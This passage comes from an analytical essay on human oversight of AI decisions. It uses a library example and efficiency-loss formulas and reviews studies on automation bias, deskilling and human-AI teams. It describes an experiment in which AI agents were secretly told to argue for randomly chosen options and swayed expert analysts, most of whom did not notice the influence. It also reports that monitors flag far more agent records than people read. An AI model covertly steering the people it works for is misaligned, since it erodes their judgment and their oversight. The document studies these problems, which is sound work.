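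Aghion and Tirole's model has no penalty for disagreeing, but one is easy to add. Suppose the librarian's favourite differs from the AI's half the time, and she loses 25 points each time she overrules it because she has to write a justification for her manager. Her average gain from learning halves, so her real authority halves too. At 50 points per disagreement, she stops looking. A manager who checked the records would then see her accept every proposal, and might conclude that she always agrees with the AI's choices.

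Somebody must also carry out what she chooses. If she books a storyteller and the AI puts him in the smallest room on a Monday morning, she has decided very little and would have less reason to research storytellers next time.

Finally, she needs some information that doesn't come through the AI. Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give an example with much higher stakes. People at the leading AI companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, so these decisions are in effect reserved. But AI agents generate some of the data used to test new models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to require more disclosure and choose examples that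 support this, but the figures come from the companies.

Doing well on some of these conditions doesn't make up for failing another. Ample time doesn't help a person judge a system if all her facts come from that system. Freedom to disagree is not enough either. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists who used an AI tool to read scans and had real control over the result, but couldn't tell when to trust the tool. They often overrode its predictions when it was confident, and often replaced their own better judgments with its predictions when it was uncertain.

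Zheng and colleagues think a person's approval is substantive only if she can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or take it to somebody else. Most approval screens don't meet this standard. Zheng and colleagues also point out that having the AI explain itself or state its confidence has not reliably improved joint performance.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

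Three Anthropic researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, tested how much control experts keep when an AI agent works on the analysis with them. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, their 2026 study recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what). Fifty of them used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, and 11 chose to work without an agent. Each analyst assessed a fictional cooperative's advice programme for farms and recommended whether to expand or stop it.

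The analysts had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity, and each choice had two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers randomly picked one option and secretly instructed the agent to favour it. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because chance determined which option the agent favoured, an analyst who ignored it would have agreed with it about 50% of the time, however strong her own preferences were. If the agents had argued for whichever method they thought best, the 86% would be almost impossible to interpret, since good analysts and a good AI might agree independently. With an even split between the two options, 86% agreement means that the agent's support made an analyst about 72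 percentage points more likely to choose an option than if the agent had supported the other one.

The agent had a strong influence on all four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that analysts agreed with the agent 92% of the time on the measure of productivity, 90% on how to weight the data, 82% on the method of comparison, and 81% on which farms the estimate should cover. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and 6% of the time when it agreed.

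Most of the analysts seem not to have noticed how much the AI agent had influenced them. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% used at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said that an argument came from the AI. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this group about as much as it influenced the analysts who gave it more credit. An older experiment without AI, described in The Transmitter, had a similar result. Manipulated prices in property listings swayed estate agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, but the estate agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

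The analysts had the formal right to make every choice, were qualified, and were free to pick either option. Being persuaded by a good argument is also not the same as giving up one's judgment, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out. But chance determined which good argument they heard, and they had no equally able advocate for the other option. Chance therefore settled most of the choices, however carefully the analysts weighed the argument.

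The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent's assigned position favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid reports that in the main analysis, which adjusted for some characteristics of the participants, this effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069, one-sided test). By then the analysts had numerical results to compare with a set threshold, although their earlier choices of method had helped produce those results.

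The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, so its influence in ordinary work may be smaller. They also tested only one task and one AI model. The study doesn't show that the agents made the work worse. The median analyst took 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without one. Three of the 50 who used an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who didn't. The analysts who worked alone had chosen to, and they were less experienced on average, so we can't credit the agent with the whole difference. Because the experiment tested AI advice, its results apply less to people who decide without a recommendation.

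### What oversight rules take for granted

Many governments that use algorithms rely on a person to catch the algorithms' mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and don't become reliable judges of an algorithm even when it is explained to them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe. An agency can buy a system it shouldn't use, assign an official to oversee it, and blame her when it goes wrong.

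Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that AI agents require more than a human in the loop.

Green's first criticism applies mainly to human review. A librarian who plans a programme from scratch doesn't have to spot errors in a draft. But if she works from an AI's suggestions, she has much the same difficulty as a reviewer, whatever the rules call her. His second criticism applies just as much to reserved decisions, since an organisation may reserve a decision for a human only to have somebody to blame.

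### Whether competence lasts

Someone who is competent to decide today may lose that competence. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system for detecting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

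A fall of six percentage points in three months is large, especially as these were experienced doctors. But the study was observational, so it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. For example, the centres carried out many more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. The result is still a good reason to worry about loss of skill.

People who use AI at work have noticed the risk themselves. In a survey of 132 engineers and scientists at Anthropic, reported by Inc. Russia, many said they were more productive with Claude, but developers feared losing the deeper skills of writing and checking code. Their fears don't show whether their skills have declined.

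In the model, fading skill makes learning harder. The librarian then learns less often, gets less practice, and finds learning harder still. Reserving a decision for her should slow this decline because she keeps practising that decision, but it won't protect what she used to learn from drawing up the rosters.

People who keep their skills can still judge less well when they use an automated tool. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the tool.

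### Keeping and testing real authority

The simplest remedy is for the person to decide before she sees the AI's view, but tests of this have had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them decide first. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with explaining the suggestions, though they didn't eliminate it. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked best. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) had veterinary radiologists record a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's. The radiologists then agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Anthropic's analysts also switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed a preference they had already stated, so the person needs to put some work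 into forming her first opinion.

Deciding first takes as long as deciding alone, plus the time to compare the two answers. The analysts who worked without an agent took 38% longer than those who had one, which gives a very rough idea of the difference, though their lack of experience may account for some of it. A calculation of the efficiency loss should include the value of that time.

Another remedy is to get options and arguments from more than one source. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest having the agent present the case for both options, but their experiment didn't test this. Michael and colleagues had earlier tested something similar in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges answered questions about a text they hadn't read. Some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer only half the time, and others heard two advisers argue against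 each other. The judges were right 74% of the time with one adviser and 84% with two. The debates were also about a third shorter than the single-adviser sessions, so hearing both sides needn't take more time. However, the advisers were people, and the questions had correct answers, unlike the choice of an events programme.

The sources also have to differ. Park found that leading commercial models were at least as rigid as the Llama model after its alignment training, so a second AI may add little if it tends toward the same answers as the first. The librarian might learn more by asking three members what they would come to on a rainy Thursday.

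Regular practice should help prevent loss of skill, but it's unclear how much a person needs. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of where the plane was. Those who usually stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew did better at these tasks. This suggests that the librarian should practise making judgments rather than filling in booking forms. If she plans one event in five without the AI and takes 40% longer over it, her total planning time rises by 8%.

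Even with these remedies in place, an organisation needs a way to check whether a person's authority is genuine. It can mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and count how many she rejects. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Five experiments described by TecnoAndroid, with 3,132 participants in all, show why such a test is worth running. The researchers asked hard questions, let people say they didn't know, and showed them AI suggestions that were always wrong. Accuracy fell to about a third of what people achieved without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped.

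A test that plants flawed proposals has to include sound ones too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every flaw. A useful score is the share of flawed proposals she rejects minus the share of sound ones she rejects. The test also needs many cases, because a reviewer who rejects 18 of 20 flawed proposals could plausibly have a true rejection rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. If one proposal in 20 is planted, she spends about 5% more time reviewing, and somebody has to write the flawed proposals and make sure none of them goes ahead by accident. But the planted flaws make checking worthwhile again. A professor at Drexel University, quoted by Inc. Russia, warns that when an AI works reliably for months, people learn that checking rarely changes anything.

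It's harder to define a flaw when the decision is about values. The library could plant a programme that ignores the librarian's stated priorities, such as one with nothing for teenagers in a year when she has said they come first. But she could catch every planted programme and still let the AI choose for her among acceptable ones. To detect that, the library could repeat Anthropic's experiment on a small scale, with her consent. When two programmes look about equally good, the library would toss a coin to decide which one the AI recommends, then record which one she picks. This takes almost none of her time. If the AI had no influence, she would pick the recommended programme in 15 or more of 20 decisions only about 2% of the time.

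## How is the efficiency loss calculated?

An events librarian with real authority will sometimes choose a worse event than the AI would have, and will usually take longer. The efficiency loss is the value the library gives up as a result. The calculation starts from a hypothetical case in which the AI decides everything, then works out how much worse the results would be, and how much more they would cost, if people made the decisions in some domains.

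### The formula

Call the set of reserved domains *R*. The loss from reserving them, in euros a month, is:

Loss(*R*) = Σ *n*(*a* − *h* + *c*) + *K*

The Σ means that we calculate *n*(*a* − *h* + *c*) for each domain in *R* and add the results. *n* is the number of decisions a month, *a* is the average value of the AI's choices, *h* is the average value of the human's, and *c* is the extra cost of human time and delay for each decision. *K* is the coupling cost, which arises when human decisions constrain the ones left to the AI.

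A domain's term is negative when the gain from the human choosing better than the AI exceeds the loss from the extra time she takes. Reserving that domain makes the library better off, so justifying it doesn't require an argument about authority.

The averages have to include rare, expensive mistakes. If one AI ban in a thousand is wrongful and costs the library 20,000 euros in court, that lowers *a* by 20 euros, but a test of 50 cases would have a 95% chance of including no such ban. The human's average, *h*, depends on what help she has and how she uses it. If she approves all the AI's proposals without checking them, *h* equals *a* and the library pays *c* without getting better decisions.

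*c* covers only extra time, including the time people spend on safeguards for their authority, such as deciding first. If staff would have to explain the AI's ban to an angry member anyway, *c* doesn't include the time that takes.

The library also has to decide what counts as a better event, because judging events by how well they reach teenagers instead of by attendance, for example, could change the sign of *a* − *h*.

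### The library's bill

The figures below are invented, and all the amounts are in euros.

| Domain | Decisions a month (*n*) | AI's advantage per decision (*a* − *h*) | Extra time and delay per decision (*c*) | Loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock orders | 400 | 3 | 5 | 3,200 |
| Staff rosters | 20 | 40 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Events programme | 10 | 10 | 30 | 400 |
| Disputes with members | 15 | −20 | 25 | 75 |

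Having a human place a stock order loses only 8 euros, but the library places 400 orders, so the total loss is 3,200 euros. Staff decisions on disputes are worth 20 euros more than the AI's on average, but the staff time costs 25 euros per dispute, so reserving disputes loses an average of 5 euros each. If the staff time cost 15 euros instead, reserving disputes would save the library 75 euros a month.

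Reserving events and disputes for people costs 475 euros, about 8% of the 5,675 euros that reserving everything would cost. The share is this low, even though people keep half the domains, because the library leaves the most expensive ones to the AI. This result depends heavily on the figures used. With 100 events a month instead of 10, reserving the events programme would cost more than reserving the stock orders.

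### When a human decision constrains the AI's

So far *K* has been zero. Now suppose the librarian books several late concerts, and the AI has to schedule overtime that costs 150 euros a month. The loss from reserving events and disputes rises from 475 to 625 euros, even if the AI draws up the best roster the concerts allow. The overtime will appear in the staffing budget, so a manager who looks only at the events budget will underestimate what the reserved decisions cost.

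The order of the work can also create coupling. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. When an AI performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the final output, so a longer chain doesn't take longer to check. A human step in the middle splits the chain in two, and a person then has to check the output of both parts.

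In their example, a person needs 5 units of time to do a step by hand, or 1 unit to instruct the AI and check the result. The AI always succeeds at half the steps and nearly always fails at the others, so people do those. If the job has ten steps and the easy and hard ones alternate, it takes 30 units. If the five easy steps come first, the AI does them as one chain that a person instructs and checks only once, and the job takes 26 units, although people and AI do the same steps as before.

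Giving a person a step can be inefficient even when she does that step better than the AI. Suppose a librarian needs a poster for an event. The AI collects the details, either she or the AI picks a picture, and the AI lays out the poster. Instructing the AI and checking its work takes her 10 minutes each time, and picking a picture herself also takes 10 minutes. The AI picks a suitable picture 80% of the time and has to try again when it doesn't, so leaving that step to the AI would take 12.5 minutes of her time on average. But having the AI make the whole poster also takes 12.5 minutes of her time on average, compared with 30 if she picks the picture and instructs and checks the AI separately for the steps before and after.

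Demirer and colleagues also looked for such chains in data on how people use AI at work. As the model predicts, an AI was more likely to carry out a given step in occupations where it also carried out the neighbouring steps. However, they relied on a language model to order each occupation's tasks, and the data record where people use AI but not how much time they save.

The model assumes that a person can tell from the finished product whether every earlier step went right. That is reasonable for a poster, but less so when one of the hidden steps is a choice about values, because a choice the librarian would have rejected may leave no visible error. When the library wants a human to make certain decisions, it can reduce the efficiency loss from coupling by grouping those decisions, preferably at the start. If the librarian chooses the season's events in one sitting, the AI can do everything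 that follows without stopping.

Reserved domains also take up the same person's time. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks, where the quality of the whole depends on the quality of every task. If a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the rest and does them better. The librarian's *h* for events is therefore likely to be higher when the AI does the rosters than when she does both. If the library estimated each row of the table with only that domain reserved, the loss from reserving everything is probably more than 5,675 euros.

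### Why the relative cost of delay rises

Computer designers have a formula for how much a slow step holds back a fast process. It goes back to Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. If human decisions take a share *f* of the original time and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Suppose a job took 100 hours, of which 5 were human decisions, and AI now speeds up the other 95.

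| Speed of the rest | Total hours | Overall speed-up | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | None | 5% |
| 10 times faster | 14.5 | 6.9 times | 34% |
| 50 times faster | 6.9 | 14.5 times | 72% |
| 500 times faster | 5.2 | 19.3 times | 96% |

However fast the AI becomes, the job still takes 5 hours, so it can never run more than 20 times faster than before.

If the AI also made the reserved decisions, 50 times faster than people do, the whole job would take 2 hours instead of 6.9. Reserving them therefore makes the job about three and a half times as long. If the AI did all its work 500 times faster than people, reserving the decisions would make the job 26 times as long, but the hours lost would rise only from 4.9 to just under 5. Whether the larger ratio matters depends on what an hour is worth. A library that publishes its spring programme five hours later loses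 nothing, but a firm whose rivals have automated the same decision may lose customers in that time. The firm's *c* then rises even though its staff work as fast as before.

Working time is also a poor measure of delay. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to hardware design, points out that elapsed time depends on when people are available and which steps have to wait for others. If the librarian needs five minutes to approve a booking but is away until Monday, the booking waits all weekend. If the AI has other work to do in the meantime, her absence may not delay anything else.

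Amdahl's formula gives the maximum possible speedup, which a real team may not reach. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents on tasks divided among them and found that they fell short of this maximum even when the tasks split cleanly into independent parts. Adding people to such a team would probably not remove the gap.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models human judgment as the slow step, with people making the decisions that an AI can't predict. If those are a fixed share of all decisions, a task twice as large takes about twice as much human effort. A better AI reduces that share, but reserving decisions for humans keeps it fixed.

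People can get around the ceiling by using the extra speed to do more work in the same time, an idea Liang credits to the computer scientist John Gustafson. If the librarian spends her 5 hours and the AI works at 50 times the old speed for the other 95, together they get through about 48 times as much work as before. This works only if the extra work needs no extra human decisions. The librarian can set one theme for a season of ten events or a hundred, but choosing each event herself would take ten times as long for a hundred as for ten. Reserving the broader decision keeps *n* small, but it means letting the AI pick the individual events.

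### Choosing which domains to reserve

An organisation that cared only about efficiency would reserve just the domains where people are worth their extra cost. But suppose holding a domain also benefits the people who hold it (a later section examines why), and we can express that benefit in euros a month. The best *R* is then the one that maximises total benefit minus Loss(*R*).

If the domains don't affect one another, the library can simply reserve every domain whose benefit exceeds its loss. If it can afford only a limited loss, it can rank the domains by benefit per euro lost and reserve them in that order until it reaches the limit. This usually gives a good selection.

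The ranking can fail badly when domains interact. Suppose disputes are worth 200 euros a month to the staff and the events programme is worth 500. The library could also reserve the one of its 20 monthly rosters that covers evening events, at a loss of 100 euros and a benefit of 60. If the same librarian is responsible for both the events and the evening roster, she can fit the concerts around her colleagues' free evenings, and the library avoids the 150 euros of overtime.

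| What the library reserves | Benefit | Loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 200 | 75 | 125 |
| Disputes and events | 700 | 625 | 75 |
| Disputes and the evening roster | 260 | 175 | 85 |
| Disputes, events and the evening roster | 760 | 575 | 185 |

Events bring in 0.91 euros of benefit for each euro of loss, and the evening roster brings in 0.60. A manager working down the ranking would reject both and stop at 125, but adding both at once gives 185, the highest result in the table.

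A small library with four domains can compare all 16 combinations. Twenty domains allow more than a million. A computer can still search these, and Demirer and colleagues show that a much quicker method exists when the work is a single sequence of steps. Estimating the interactions between domains is harder, because 20 domains have 190 pairs.

The benefits are hard to estimate too, because the people who know them have a reason to exaggerate. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) studies firms that don't know which tasks their workers prefer, and argues that new technology can affect the division of tasks very differently when firms know little about those preferences. The benefit and the efficiency loss may also rise together. For example, a librarian who loves planning events may well be the one who takes longest to plan them. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable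 Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that under some hourly contracts an employer can't stop people from spending extra time on tasks they enjoy, which gives the employer another motive to automate those tasks.

The library can partly avoid the problem by starting from the cost. Reserving the events programme for the librarian adds 550 euros a month to the bill, including the overtime. Whoever pays the bill can then ask whether this is worth at least that much, without putting an exact value on it.

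### A fixed division or case-by-case deferral?

A fixed division gives every case in a domain to either humans or the AI, so it misses gains from splitting the cases between them. Suppose nine of the 15 monthly disputes are about fees and six are about behaviour. The AI does better on fees by 10 euros a case, and staff do better on behaviour by 65 euros a case. These figures average out to the 20-euro advantage for staff in the original table.

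After paying 25 euros for staff time, the library gains 40 euros for each behaviour dispute that goes to staff and loses 35 for each fee dispute. Reserving all disputes for staff therefore loses 75 euros a month compared with leaving them to the AI. Perfect case-by-case deferral, which sends only the behaviour disputes to staff, gains 240 euros a month.

A real deferral system sometimes wrongly predicts whether a human or the AI will do better. If it sends 20% of each kind of dispute to the wrong decision-maker, the gain falls from 240 to 129. If it misdirects more than 43%, the library would do better to leave every dispute to the AI.

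The library could also get the full 240 euros from a fixed rule that reserves disputes about behaviour for humans and leaves fees to the AI. The library can describe that boundary in advance, so it doesn't need to predict anything. Deferral beats a well-chosen fixed rule only when the AI can spot differences between cases that nobody could have written into the rule.

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well four language models could divide decisions between themselves and a human. The human and the AI tried to finish a small maze in as few turns as possible, and on each turn the model either moved its own marker or gave the move to the human. Three of the models could solve such mazes reliably alone. They gave the human the first move about 80% of the time when the human was closer to the target, and almost never otherwise. The fourth solved only 22% of mazes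 alone, and its choices didn't depend on who was closer. A weak AI may therefore be bad both at deciding and at recognising when a person should decide.

None of the models gave the human the first move without recommending a direction. The human could ignore this advice, but the decision was not left entirely to a person. Li and colleagues used an artificial task with only four human players, all of whom co-wrote the paper, so the percentages may not hold for other people or more realistic tasks.

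*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) describes a policy that adjusts how much weight an organisation gives an AI's recommendations as evidence about the AI accumulates. The alternative to the AI is a separately validated process, which needn't be a person. In simulations, the policy scored better than fixed delegation and four other rules under most conditions. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the validated process did best. Dixon chose the measure of success, and the rules could rank differently under other measures.

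The harm deferral does to people is harder to put into a formula. Staff who don't know which disputes will reach them can't tell members in advance who will hear their cases, and they have less chance to develop a consistent approach. They can also lose their share of the work suddenly. If the AI improves by 45 euros per behaviour dispute, staff still handle these disputes better, but the difference is worth less than the cost of their time. An efficient deferral system would then send them no disputes instead of six a month. Under the fixed rule, they would keep all six, at a loss of 30 euros a month.

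Whether certainty about who decides justifies a fixed rule depends on which disputes the rule reserves. Perfect deferral is worth 315 euros a month more than reserving all disputes, so it is still better even if it eliminates the whole 200-euro benefit to staff. It has no financial advantage over reserving only behaviour disputes, so even a small benefit to staff from knowing which decisions are theirs favours the fixed rule in that case.

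### When authority changes how hard people try

All these calculations treat *a* and *h* as fixed, but people may work harder on decisions that are theirs to make. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to study this. The principal is now an organisation, such as the town that owns the library, and the librarian is its agent. The AI finds the town's favourite option with probability *E*, without effort. The librarian learns the options with probability *e*, which depends on how hard she tries.

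If the decision is hers, she picks her favourite when she knows the options and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. If the decision is the AI's, it picks the town's favourite when it has found it, and her knowledge matters only when it hasn't. This second arrangement is close to case-by-case deferral. The town's expected payoffs are:

She decides: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

The AI decides: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

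*B*, *b*, α and β mean the same as before, with the town as principal and the librarian as agent. She again stops when a little more effort would cost her more than it gained:

She decides: (1 − *E*β)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

The AI decides: (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*)

Unless she likes the town's favourite as much as her own, the left side is larger when she decides, so she tries harder. When the AI decides, much of what she learns goes unused, and Athey and colleagues warn that she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

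Here is an invented example with *B* = 100, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, in which effort costs her *be*²/2.

| How often the AI finds the best option | How often she learns the options if she decides | Town's payoff if she decides | How often she learns the options if the AI decides | Town's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 83.0 | 80% | 77.6 |
| 50% | 75% | 80.0 | 50% | 72.5 |
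| 80% | 60% | 86.0 | 20% | 83.6 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 92.4 | 5% | 95.2 |

The town is better off leaving the decision to her until the AI finds the best option about 88% of the time, even though the AI's choice is better for the town than hers whenever both know the options. Athey told Miller (2020), who described the research for Stanford's business school, that putting people in charge "motivates them to pay attention".

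This makes it easy to measure *h* wrongly. Suppose the AI finds the best option half the time and is already in charge, so the librarian learns the options only half the time. If the town tested her choices at that level of effort, letting her decide would seem to lower its payoff from 72.5 to 70. But if the town actually gave her the decision, she would try harder and the payoff would rise to 80. The town would therefore record an efficiency loss even though reserving the decision for her produces a gain.

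A better AI can also make the town worse off. If the librarian decides, the town's payoff falls from 83 to 80 when the AI's success rate rises from 20% to 50%, because she relies more on an AI that still often can't help. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one biased against its workers' preferences, so that the workers have a reason to make their own choice.

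Their paper is purely theoretical and deliberately leaves out pay and other ways to motivate people. A town that could reward the librarian for good programmes would have less need to motivate her with authority. Effort also matters less when the AI rarely fails. In the example, if the AI finds the best option 95% of the time, the town loses nearly 3 points by leaving the decision to her, however much harder she tries.

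## How large are the losses in practice?

Few researchers have measured what an organisation loses by reserving a whole domain for people. Doing so requires having people decide every case, having an AI decide the same cases, and comparing the results and the time taken. Most researchers have instead studied people who overrule a recommendation or work alongside an AI. These studies help estimate the two main parts of the loss, the difference in quality (*a* − *h* in the formula) and the cost of extra time (*c*), but how much each study helps depends on the arrangement it tested.

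### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The best-known field evidence that human discretion causes losses predates modern AI. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings and could ignore them, so the study is about how people use advice from a statistical tool.

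The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, a useful gain in jobs that many people leave within months. Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often each manager made an exception, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if they had noticed something the test missed. Where firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers were giving up tenure to get more productive workers.

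The study compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from, but it did not randomly assign how often each manager overruled the test. Managers who overrule it often may also run workplaces that people are keen to leave.

Even taken at face value, the result measures the loss from letting managers overrule the test, not the loss from reserving hiring for them. Suppose a manager overrules the test in one hire out of five, and each of those workers stays 10 days less than the test's choice would have. The firm loses an average of 2 days per hire, because she and the test agree on the other four. If the firm dropped the test, she might choose differently from it in half her hires, and the average loss could be larger.

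Each extra disagreement might lose more or less than the 10 days lost per override, because when she can see the score, she overrules it only if she feels strongly about an applicant. If her strong feelings come from what she learned in the interview, the overrides are her best disagreements, and the extra ones will lose more days each. If they come from liking people who remind her of herself, the overrides are her worst, and the extra ones will lose fewer.

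She might also interview people more carefully if she couldn't leave the decision to a score, as Athey and colleagues' model would predict. And the firm could check her choices against a result they both cared about, but a library may have no such result for its events programme.

### People and AI deciding together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Afroogh and colleagues drew on, pooled 370 results from experiments with AI systems published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results too are mostly evidence about advice.

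On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They still did better, on average, than people without AI, so Martech Zone is wrong to say that the combination does worse than either alone. This matters because when an organisation reserves a decision for a person, the losses can be very different depending on whether she gets the AI's advice.

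Two of the experiments show how large the difference is. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and in the other they identified birds in photographs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice | Loss from reserving without advice | Loss from reserving with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 18 points | 4 points |
| Birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | −8 points | −17 points |

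The losses are measured against leaving everything to the AI, so a negative loss is a gain. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, uses the hotel reviews to warn against having people make final decisions on tasks they do worse than AI. Leaving the final decision on the reviews to people lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Anyone with another reason to keep that decision with people could therefore do so with little loss of accuracy, provided those people got the AI's advice. In the bird task, leaving the final decision to people caused no loss.

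Only about a tenth of the experiments' results came from creative tasks, though MIT Sloan lists such tasks among those where combinations of people and AI are most likely to succeed. Ju and Aral (2026) have since reported a much larger experiment on a creative task in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only a person could submit an ad.

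People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per worker than people with a human partner, and independent raters judged their text to be better. Pairs of people produced better images and more varied ads. The researchers ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

This arrangement is closest to human review, since a person gives the final approval. It shows that output can rise a lot even when a human step is required. The comparison was with pairs of people rather than with an AI that could submit its own ads, so it doesn't measure the loss from requiring that step. The people with AI partners also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, so some of them may have had little real authority over what they submitted.

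### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the loss from a reserved decision, because it recorded the same professionals' performance with and without the AI. The study recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each patient they read, the radiologists estimated the probability of each of several conditions and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

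Each radiologist worked in four ways: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. Most of these medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was given only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy, and they took about 4% longer. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

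To explain why good advice didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log odds before)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that she doesn't. Combining the evidence correctly requires giving both terms a weight of 1, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. That mistake alone would still have left them better off, because their estimates would have moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

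The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure looks like evidence for the condition, because 30% is well above 10%. The formula therefore raises her estimate to 67%. But the AI's lower estimate was based on the same shadow, so she probably should have lowered hers.

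The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by how someone making this mistake would respond to the AI. They measured error as the gap between the probability a radiologist gave and the specialists' verdict, scored as 0 or 1. The average error across the whole experiment was 0.22.

| Expected response to the AI's prediction | Share of assessments | Change in error after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
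| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of the assessments almost exactly cancels out the smaller harm in the rest. Averages also don't show the differences between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. Training might therefore make advice more useful, though this experiment didn't test that.

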